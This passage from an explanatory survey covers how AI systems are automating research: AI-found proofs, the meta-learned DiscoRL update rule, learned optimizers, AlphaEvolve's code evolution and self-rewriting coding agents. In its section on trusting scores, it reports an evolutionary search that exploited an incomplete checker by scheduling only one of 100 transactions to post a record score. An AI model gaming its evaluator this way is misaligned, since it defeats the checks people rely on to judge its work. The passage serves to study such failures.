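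Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, at one point proposing how long a certain chain of constructions should be, a suggestion he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the proof took months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician and argues that current AI could not have done it alone.

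That was a fair description of the Riemann proof, but it fits the VP ≠ VNP proof badly. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes reporting by *Quanta Magazine* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. (Williams puts the number of results at 706.)

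Anthropic has described how it organized an earlier project of this kind, a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents divided the theorem into smaller statements, kept a plain-language description of each, and proved them in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. Anthropic says the agents ran on a general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

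It is much less clear how the companies trained the models behind the November proofs. The description "general-purpose" suggests the usual pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, perhaps with a great deal of practice on checkable mathematics, though this is a guess. If so, their method would descend from AlphaProof's. A search over learners could also have contributed part of the training without outsiders knowing.

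The accounts do show that the models were searching over proofs. A person or another model set the target, agents tried routes toward it, and Lean accepted or rejected the result. This is very close to the exception Hughes and colleagues allowed for, in which a model recombines ideas in its context while something outside it checks whether they are valid. That exception seems to have been much larger than they expected. Their statement that the limits of foundation models show up when one looks for new and correct solutions in a narrow field is out of date for mathematics.

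The episode doesn't refute Hughes and colleagues altogether, because their claim was about an unending supply of discoveries, and each of these projects stopped when the checker accepted a proof of the target statement. The whole arrangement of companies, mathematicians and models looks closer to open-ended. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a result that OpenAI had announced, and his method comes from the same line of argument. The arrangement fits another of Hughes and colleagues' examples, a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising a student in the field. But people in the arrangement still choose many of the problems and decide which results to build on.

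The Riemann proof also illustrates the worry about learnability. Torres reports that Alpöge released the Lean code without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A human observer can be certain that the theorem is true but unable to use the proof to predict anything about the next result. Mathematicians expect to distill its ideas over the coming years, and if they succeed, the proof will have been learnable all along. For now, the proof is superhuman, at least in length, and meets the novelty condition much better than the learnability condition.

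Unlike most fields, mathematics has a checker that is almost impossible to fool. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. The disagreement is largely about how many important things have a good test. Silver and Sutton think the world is full of usable signals, from sales figures to carbon dioxide levels. But these signals can mislead more easily than the proof checker Lean. Sales can rise for bad reasons, while Lean accepts a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem only if the checker has a bug or somebody has stated the theorem wrongly.

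Stanley and Lehman's argument gets more support from a failed attempt than from the successful ones. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related bound, which the company describes as an unintended by-product. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one agent in that run, which worked for three and a half hours on instructions from another copy of Claude. The agent found that the suggested approach did not work. It then used the same mathematical object in a different way and claimed a result by a route its instructions had not mentioned.

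## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule found by meta-learning

People wrote the learning rules for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and, as far as outsiders know, the models behind the November proofs. The clearest exception is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. An outer loop produced its learning rule, so it is the best test so far of Clune's hope that AI could learn its own learning algorithm.

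### What an update rule does

A reinforcement learning agent's update rule turns the record of what it did, what happened and what reward it got into changes to its network. DQN, an earlier DeepMind method that learned to play Atari video games, uses a typical rule of the kind people write. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, the rule computes a target for that estimate:

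$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the new situation it is in, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the estimate was 5, the agent received a reward of 1, its best estimate from the new situation is 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is then 6.94, so the rule raises the estimate slightly from 5. The agent is learning partly from its own later estimate, which researchers call bootstrapping.

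Here, people decided that the network should predict future reward and that the target should come from the next estimate. In DiscoRL, the outer loop determines both.

### How the outer loop finds a rule

In DiscoRL, a second network, the meta-network, sets the agent's targets. The agent outputs a policy $\pi$ (its probabilities for each action) and two lists of numbers: $y$, which depends on the situation, and $z$, which also depends on the action. Nobody decides what $y$ and $z$ mean. The meta-network takes in a short stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings, and works backward from the end, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened afterward. It then produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, gives the agent's loss in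 simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o \in \{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat o, o_\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the agent's three outputs, $D$ measures the gap between each output and its target, and $\theta$ is the agent's weights. The last term trains extra outputs whose meaning people did specify, including an ordinary estimate of future reward.

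The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. To improve it, the outer loop has to know how a change in the meta-network's weights $\eta$ would affect the reward $J$ that agents earn:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

This is the meta-gradient, which multiplies the effect of the rule on the agent's weights by the effect of those weights on reward. For example, an agent might have a single weight, and the rule might be a single number, the target for that weight. Each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to the target, so raising the target by 1 leaves the weight 0.1 higher. If each unit of weight earns the agent 5 more points, raising the target by 1 earns 0.5 more points, so the outer loop raises the target. DiscoRL does this calculation through a window of several updates, for every weight in the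 meta-network, and combines the results from a large population of agents. Each agent plays in its own environment, but they all share one rule.

Byrnes estimated that an outer loop would get only dozens of bits of information about a new learning algorithm, because each trial would take weeks. DiscoRL gets information before a trial finishes. As in MAML, it uses a gradient, so each short window of learning shows how to change the whole rule to improve it.

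### Scores, transfer and compute

The team ran the process twice. The table shows what each run used, according to the *Paper Notes*.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments for discovery | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| TPUv3 cores (Google's AI chips) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hours | 64 | 60 |

Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari games, ahead of the published hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on the usual Atari scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also took less time than MuZero, a strong DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game.

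That comparison gives Disco57 an advantage, because the outer loop trained the rule on the same 57 games. The agents in the final test started from scratch, but the rule could have adapted to Atari. Its results on other games are better evidence. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods although none of those games were used in discovery. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without any special help for that game.

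More varied environments produced a better rule. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban. Neither game was used in discovery. Google DeepMind reports that the rule still works for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the discovery runs.

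Finding the best Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, or the length of roughly three ordinary experiments on each game. A human researcher who invented a new rule with so few experiments would be doing very well. The chips used to discover Disco103 could have performed at most about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations at peak speed, nearly twenty thousand times fewer than the outside estimate for Grok 4. A frontier lab could easily pay for a discovery run like this, but a run with frontier-sized learners inside it would cost far more.

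### What the rule learned to predict

Nobody had defined what the outputs $y$ and $z$ should mean, but their values often spike before important events such as a large reward. They also carry information about how undecided the agent's policy will be in the near future, which people don't usually ask an agent to predict. They depend on different parts of the screen than the policy or the ordinary reward estimate does. When the researchers disturbed later predictions, the current targets changed a lot, so the outer loop had found a form of bootstrapping by itself.

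People still designed the agent's network, the form of the loss and the procedure for training the meta-network. The rule is itself a network, so it can't be written as a short equation like DQN's update rule, and researchers understand only part of what it does.

### Tests by other people

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, and two groups tried the rule in late 2026 on problems it was not made for.

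Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, gave Disco103 and DQN the same tiny networks and 4 million steps on each of six tasks. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and lower on the other four tasks, including a lunar landing task (94 against 188). This is a harsh test, since DiscoRL's discovery agents trained for 20 million steps or more and learned from images with larger networks, but it does show that the rule isn't a drop-in improvement for small problems.

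Gaspard's main experiment replaced the human-designed games used for discovery with 16 random neural networks. Each network acts as a game by computing the next state from the current state and the player's action. The reward depends partly on matching a randomly generated strategy. After 224.8 million steps, the learned rule had improved on its random starting point in all 26 games Gaspard tested, but DQN beat it on all six human-designed tasks. This was one discovery run on a small budget, so the shortfall may come from the random games or from too little training. If random games are enough, supplying the outer loop with environments would take almost no resources.

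*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 in teams, where each agent's partner is also learning. In short training runs on a navigation task, Disco103's team gained 1.07 points. But when the trained agent was paired with its original, untrained partner, it did 0.12 points worse than before training, so the partner's learning had hidden the agent's decline. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for teams. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners and MAPPO scored 2.99, though MAPPO scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with.

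### Earlier attempts

DeepMind had been working toward this for years. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used meta-gradients to adjust the settings of an existing rule while an agent trained. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used an outer loop to find a whole rule, called Learned Policy Gradient, which included its own alternative to estimates of future reward. Discovery ran only in toy environments, but the rule then achieved what the paper called "non-trivial performance" on Atari. Five years later, discovery in much richer environments produced a rule with a leading Atari score.

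Outside reinforcement learning, a learned update rule would have to replace Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of that weight's step. It takes little extra computation and works on almost everything. A learned optimizer replaces Adam's formula with a small network, which an outer loop trains to make other networks learn quickly.

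Google's VeLO, from 2022, is the largest attempt to meta-learn an optimizer. Its outer loop used about 4,000 TPU-months. The resulting optimizer needed no tuning, but it did poorly on training runs much larger or longer than those it was meta-trained on. Searches over short programs, in the style of AutoML-Zero, produced more usable results. One such search at Google found the Lion optimizer in 2023, although AdamW remained the default.

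In 2024, Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon, a hand-designed optimizer and a serious challenger to AdamW. It treats each matrix of weights as a unit instead of adjusting every weight separately. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes several efforts to adapt it to large-scale language model training. Learned optimizers have since improved too. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports one that was trained on four tiny image-recognition tasks and then beat a well-tuned AdamW on every larger task tested. But Muon reached the lowest loss on a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

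Architecture search went through a similar cycle. In 2016, Google researchers trained 12,800 small image classifiers on 800 GPUs to find one good design. But people designed the transformer, which appeared a year later and took over the field. Search did contribute a small part to later transformers. In 2017, a Google team searched automatically over activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal values, and settled on $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. Many open language models, including Meta's Llama family, use a gated version of this curve. Other researchers had already proposed the same curve by hand, so the search may deserve more credit for popularizing it than for inventing it.

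### The cost of looking far ahead

Calculating a meta-gradient through a series of updates requires storing or reconstructing each one, so the memory or computation needed grows with the number of updates. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop DiscoRL, say in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that this often forces researchers to use small models and short windows of updates.

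A rough calculation shows why. For a model with a billion weights, saving the weights and Adam's two running averages takes 12 gigabytes per update, at four bytes per number. Eight updates take 96 gigabytes, about all the memory of one of the TPUs that Kemaev and colleagues used. For a model with a trillion weights, the same eight updates take 96 terabytes, and a long training run has many thousands of updates.

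Their method cuts the working memory for each update by up to 95% and the running time by up to 25%. It doesn't remove the separate memory needed for the saved copies. They measured memory and time on language models of up to 16 billion weights but didn't try to discover a useful rule at that size. They wrote that applying meta-gradients to networks with billions of weights "remains an open question".

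Short windows also cause a problem known as short-horizon bias. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces a network's error right away, because the weights stop bouncing around. An outer loop that evaluates only the next eight updates will therefore favor a tiny learning rate, and the network will learn far too slowly over the next hundred thousand updates. DiscoRL reduced the problem by training its agents for up to 200 million steps, so that the rule was meta-trained on agents both early and late in training, although each gradient still covered only a short window.

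Even a complete pretraining run can be too short to show which optimizer is better. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) pretrained small language models with Muon or AdamW and then finetuned them on math questions. Muon consistently reached a lower pretraining loss. With 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining data, it also gave the better model after finetuning, judged by how much the model learned and how little it forgot. With more data, AdamW gave the better model, and this switch happened with less data for larger models. An outer loop that scored optimizers by pretraining loss, or tested them only on small runs, would have chosen Muon.

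Using DiscoRL on language models would also require redesigning part of it. Its agents make a separate list of predictions for each possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step. The rule has also been trained only on games. One hobbyist converted the released code to the software most language model researchers use, to try the rule on language models, but the announcement, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, gives no results. No developer has reported using DiscoRL to train a frontier model.

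Meta-gradients have been used to select training data for language models. For *DataRater* (2025), a DeepMind team that overlapped with DiscoRL's trained a network to judge which pretraining examples are worth keeping, based on the learning progress of eight language models with 400 million weights each. The team then tested the filtered data on models with up to a billion weights. Training the filter took about 58% as much computation as training one billion-weight model. If such a filter also worked at a thousand times that scale, training it would add little to the total computation.

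### Rules that AI wrote for language models

A cheaper approach leaves out meta-gradients and has a language model write candidate rules as code. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, applied it to the stage in which developers adjust a model toward answers people prefer. A common hand-designed method, DPO, uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$. Here $\rho$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a setting. GPT-4 wrote about 100 alternatives. The researchers finetuned a model with 7 billion weights on each and had GPT-4 grade the resulting conversations. They named their favorite DiscoPOP (no relation to DiscoRL):

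$$f(\rho) = (1-w)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + w\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad w = \text{sigmoid}(\beta\rho/\tau)$$

On a separate test, DiscoPOP's model won 13.21% of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 11.23% for DPO's. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gain is modest. The candidate that scored highest during the search, at 7.978 out of 10 against DPO's 7.888, won only 10.68% on the separate test, less than DPO. This looks like meta-overfitting. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on the separate tests, so those tests no longer give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

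*Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026) reports a largely negative result. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They represented this penalty as a small neural network and evolved it over 180 training runs of a model with 1.7 billion weights. Evolution added only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over a randomly initialized penalty, though it made results more consistent. A simple penalty they designed by hand raised accuracy on grade-school math from 81.2% to 86.7%. They had enough compute to test only a few variants per round, so their estimates of which way to adjust the network were very noisy. Byrnes had predicted this kind of compute shortage.

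AI agents made larger gains in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They started from GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. The agents, based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, proposed, implemented and tested 63 changes on a math model with 1.5 billion weights. The best variant raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. On the 2025 AIME competition, the model trained with it solved 13 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts, up from 8.

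One of the two main ideas behind the winner, "analytic-variance scaling", is less new than it sounds. It divides by the square root of the right-hand side of this identity, while GRPO uses the left-hand side:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i^2 - \mu^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $G$ is the number of answers. The two sides are always equal, so the formulas differ only in how they avoid dividing by zero. An earlier variant had replaced GRPO's scaling with one computed over a whole batch, and this step essentially restored GRPO's version. The agents also changed a formatting penalty and another setting in this step, and either may explain the improvement.

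The winner's other idea is a real change. It calculates the group's average from properly formatted answers only. When badly formatted answers are included, they lower the average, so a properly formatted wrong answer can score above it, and training then reinforces that answer.

Xia and colleagues also selected variants by the same overall score they report, and picking the best of 64 noisy results exaggerates the gain. Their record of the search is still useful. The winner descended from a variant that scored 44.2, well below GRPO. The search had kept that variant because it seemed likely to lead to better ones. In 11 of 21 rounds, the best descendant came from a parent that was not the top scorer, much as Stanley and Lehman would expect. Each candidate needed its own training run, which limited how many the agents could try. Xia and colleagues have not yet shown that the winning variant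 helps with anything besides math.

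## AlphaEvolve: evolving code that trains and serves frontier models

The agents that rewrote GRPO had to train a model each time they scored an idea. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar loop, mostly on code that takes much less computation to score. Google has used some of the best-scoring code to train Gemini, its family of frontier models.

### How the loop works

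A person supplies a working program, which can be crude, and a second program that scores any version of the first. Markers in the first program's code show which parts may change. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small image classifier whose network design and training settings can change and whose score includes its accuracy.

The software picks one program from an archive as the parent, adds some other good ones as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model returns an edit that gives the exact lines to find and the new lines to replace them with. In the classifier example, the model doubles the number of network blocks from three to six and swaps the Adam optimizer for AdamW. The software applies the edit, runs the scoring program and stores the new version in the archive with its score. This cycle repeats, often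 thousands of times. The software runs easy tests on each new version first, so a broken program wastes little computation.

The archive keeps programs for their variety as well as their scores. It borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that saves the best example of each of many kinds, and from "island" methods, in which several populations evolve mostly separately. The reasoning is close to Stanley and Lehman's, that a program with a modest score today may contain an idea that proves useful in a later one.

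Earlier systems for evolving programs changed the code with handwritten mutation rules, which are hard to design well. A language model trained on a great deal of code can instead propose changes that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind first used this approach in FunSearch, its 2023 system for finding mathematical constructions. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can work with scores that take hours to compute.

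### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, which works for complex numbers. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

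AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by adjusting the numbers in a candidate method until it gives the right product. Over 15 successive edits, the language models changed the program's optimizer, starting values and loss function, for instance by adding a penalty that pushes the numbers toward whole or half values. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and counted the multiplications in the best method that version found. An outer loop was therefore improving an inner one, but the inner loop learned only how to multiply small matrices.

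Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Applying it repeatedly makes the work of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices grow as $n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792}$ instead of $n^{2.807}$. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues note that those don't work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other open problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

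### What reached Gemini

The faster code in Gemini's training is a separate result. A kernel is a small program that runs one heavy operation on a chip. The chip has to process a large matrix multiplication in pieces called tiles, and badly chosen tiles leave it waiting for data. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else is running. Engineers either wrote a rule for choosing it or repeated a search for each new shape.

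AlphaEvolve evolved the rule. Its score was the kernel's running time on Google's TPU chips for matrix shapes that the team had collected from real users of the kernel. Half of the shapes guided the search and the other half tested the result. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. They say the search took days where engineers had needed months. (The company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.)

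This kernel took up only a small share of training time. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, each call takes $1/1.23 = 81\%$ as long as before, a saving of 19%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of it, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only about 5%.

On a very large run, 1% is still a lot of computing. A run the size of Grok 4's, at $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, would save $5 \times 10^{24}$, enough to train GPT-3 about sixteen times or to repeat DiscoRL's larger discovery run more than 160 times. If the run cost $500 million, the saving would be $5 million, and Google would get it again on each later run that used the kernel in the same way. But suppose the largest runs grow tenfold every two years. A 1% saving lets a lab do about 1.01 times as much training with the same chips, and growth at that pace delivers as much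 in

$$730 \times \log_{10}\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 3 \text{ days}$$

A lab that found four such savings every year would gain less than two weeks a year. That is an excellent return on a few days of automated work, but it barely changes which labs are at the frontier.

Google's data centers gained too. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine, and a machine that runs out of memory while its processors sit idle is wasting the processors. AlphaEvolve produced a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

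$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Say a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes free, both shares are a quarter and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free, the shares are a half and an eighth, and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, because on the second it would leave 56 gigabytes of memory but only 4 processors free.

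The team tested the formula in a simulator on recent workload data not used in the search, then deployed it across the fleet. By the team's measurements, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025, it had been in use for more than a year. The fleet also runs Google's other services, so only part of this gain goes to AI.

AlphaEvolve also edited low-level code to speed up the attention kernel of a widely used transformer model by 32%. The model answers users' requests. In an upcoming TPU, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, but standard chip-design software independently caught the same waste, so the chip would probably have had the improvement anyway.

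### Google's reports since then

Google DeepMind's one-year review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the extra writing done for each piece of stored data by 20%.

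The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction reported in May 2025 remains the best public figure. It mentions progress on "neural network building blocks" without saying whether any of them went into Gemini. The closest example to a change in a learner comes from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. The transformer is not a frontier model, and the review doesn't say what changed. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that Google was selling the system to all its cloud customers.

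### Component or engineering?

AlphaEvolve varied code, selected among the variants using a score that people had written, and produced a result that reached a frontier model. It is the clearest case so far of such a result reaching a frontier model. The kernel is part of Gemini's learner if a learner includes the code that trains it, and the component claim explicitly covers code.

Yet the new tiling doesn't change how Gemini learns. It changes the order in which the chip does its arithmetic but not the mathematical operation, so the same data and training rule should give the same weights, apart from rounding. The score used to select the tiling rule measured only runtime, not whether a model learns more from each example or forgets less. DiscoRL, by contrast, changes the learning method itself, but it has no reported use in frontier models.

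A skeptic can also point out that automated search for good tile sizes is older than language models, and Novikov and colleagues name it as one of the two traditional methods. AlphaEvolve added a general rule, written as code that engineers can read, which covers new shapes without another search. This is better automated engineering and supports the component claim for efficient code, but it is very weak evidence about training rules or environments.

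The same loop could in principle work on the learner itself, as the image classifier example suggests. The obstacle is the compute needed to score each candidate. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. On a chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, that is $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a millionth of the compute in a Grok 4 training run. A search over training rules would therefore have to test them on far smaller models and risk meta-overfitting. A search for faster kernels doesn't need a smaller stand-in, because it can time the real kernel on the real chip.

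The process is not open-ended either. People choose the fixed score that each search optimizes, and when the search ends they choose the next one. AlphaEvolve does involve some self-improvement, since Gemini models wrote the edits that made training Gemini faster, but Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each cycle of this feedback loop takes months.

### How much the evolution adds

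Novikov and colleagues tested whether the archive matters by always giving the language model the same starting program instead of one from the archive. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Outside groups have since compared similar searches with simpler ones, and the archive looks less important in their results.

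In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each. Their better baseline has a model generate a batch of programs, shows it a random few that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It never selects for high scores. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, and those of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on six. It did badly on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, finding 438 spheres to AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

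Selection without an archive can also do well. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, keep only the best program so far and ask a model for hundreds of edits to it at a time. Using eight GPUs and an open model with about 20 billion weights, they beat AlphaEvolve in under five hours at packing 26 circles into a square, scoring 2.63598 against 2.63586. They also beat it narrowly on an Erdős problem, but fell well short on a problem about sums and differences of sets. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records for $28, from a single script with no archive.

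Records of the searches help to explain this. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs, each 100 steps long, of four publicly available systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the winning program was typically six edits away from the starting one, so most of each run went into branches that did not lead to the winner.

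These comparisons are fragile too. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of several tasks. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud regions, the method that ranked last after one run each ranked first when each kept its best of 40 runs. All of these tasks can be scored quickly, and they often have a published record to aim at. Xia and colleagues' search over training rules, by contrast, did benefit from keeping weaker parents. Google has not published a comparison with simpler search for the Gemini kernel. On present evidence, though, most of these systems' performance comes from a capable pretrained model and a reliable score, and the archive, the part closest to open-ended search, adds less than its designers expected.

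### Trusting the score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This rules out problems that need a laboratory experiment or a person's judgment, and creates a risk wherever the evaluator is incomplete.

Oved and colleagues found a good example in a task to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The checker tested whether a schedule was valid but not whether it included every transaction. With enough runs, one method produced a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

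Google's two clearest successes avoided this by limiting what the search could change. A new tiling rule can slow the kernel but can't make its answer wrong, and the scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. Edits to the attention kernel could have made its output wrong, so the team checked each one against the original on random inputs, after which experts confirmed the final version was correct for every possible input.

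Scores can mislead even when the search isn't gaming them. Running times vary between measurements, so *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which evolves GPU kernels, repeats its measurements and discards outliers. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) searched for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, and for several rounds its fast estimate of a code's strength was too high. A genetic algorithm with no language model did 47% better on a part of the score that was exact, using 14,000 evaluations to the language-model search's 213,000. However, exact calculation showed that the language model's best codes were stronger.

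Formal verification, as in the Lean proofs, is a stricter test. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how Google used it with teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms. Formal verification suits problems with a precise definition of correctness, and we don't yet have one for "learns well from new experience".

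Writing a good evaluator takes people a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. How people pose the problem can also matter more than the search. For an uncertainty inequality in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to be easier to optimize and to include more functions. Every method they tried on the new version, including the simplest, reached 0.3482 for $20, an improvement about twenty times as large.

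## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve rewrites kernels and scheduling rules, but people wrote the loop that does the rewriting, and a run doesn't change that loop. Since 2025, several groups have built agents that edit their own code. Coding agents are a natural place to start because their own code is a program they can edit, and an agent that becomes a better programmer might make better changes to itself.

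### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility function, which measures how well it is doing. It then searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would help. The proof must also show that searching longer for a different rewrite would not be better. This second condition let Schmidhuber show that the machine never gets stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

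Nobody can write such proofs for a modern agent. Suppose a coding agent could give itself a tool that runs a project's tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a language model with billions of weights will respond to it, and a tool that helps on one project may lead the agent into mistakes on another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, with Clune as last author) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment that makes the change and tests whether the new agent solves more coding problems.

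Testing a change doesn't provide the guarantee that Schmidhuber's proof requirement did. A change can test well by luck, or test badly and later lead to a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore keeps an archive of its earlier agents, as POET does with terrains and AlphaEvolve does with programs.

### One turn of the cycle

The DGM starts with a single agent, made of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other can only display or overwrite an entire file. The model's weights never change, so the search can alter only the scaffold.

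Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

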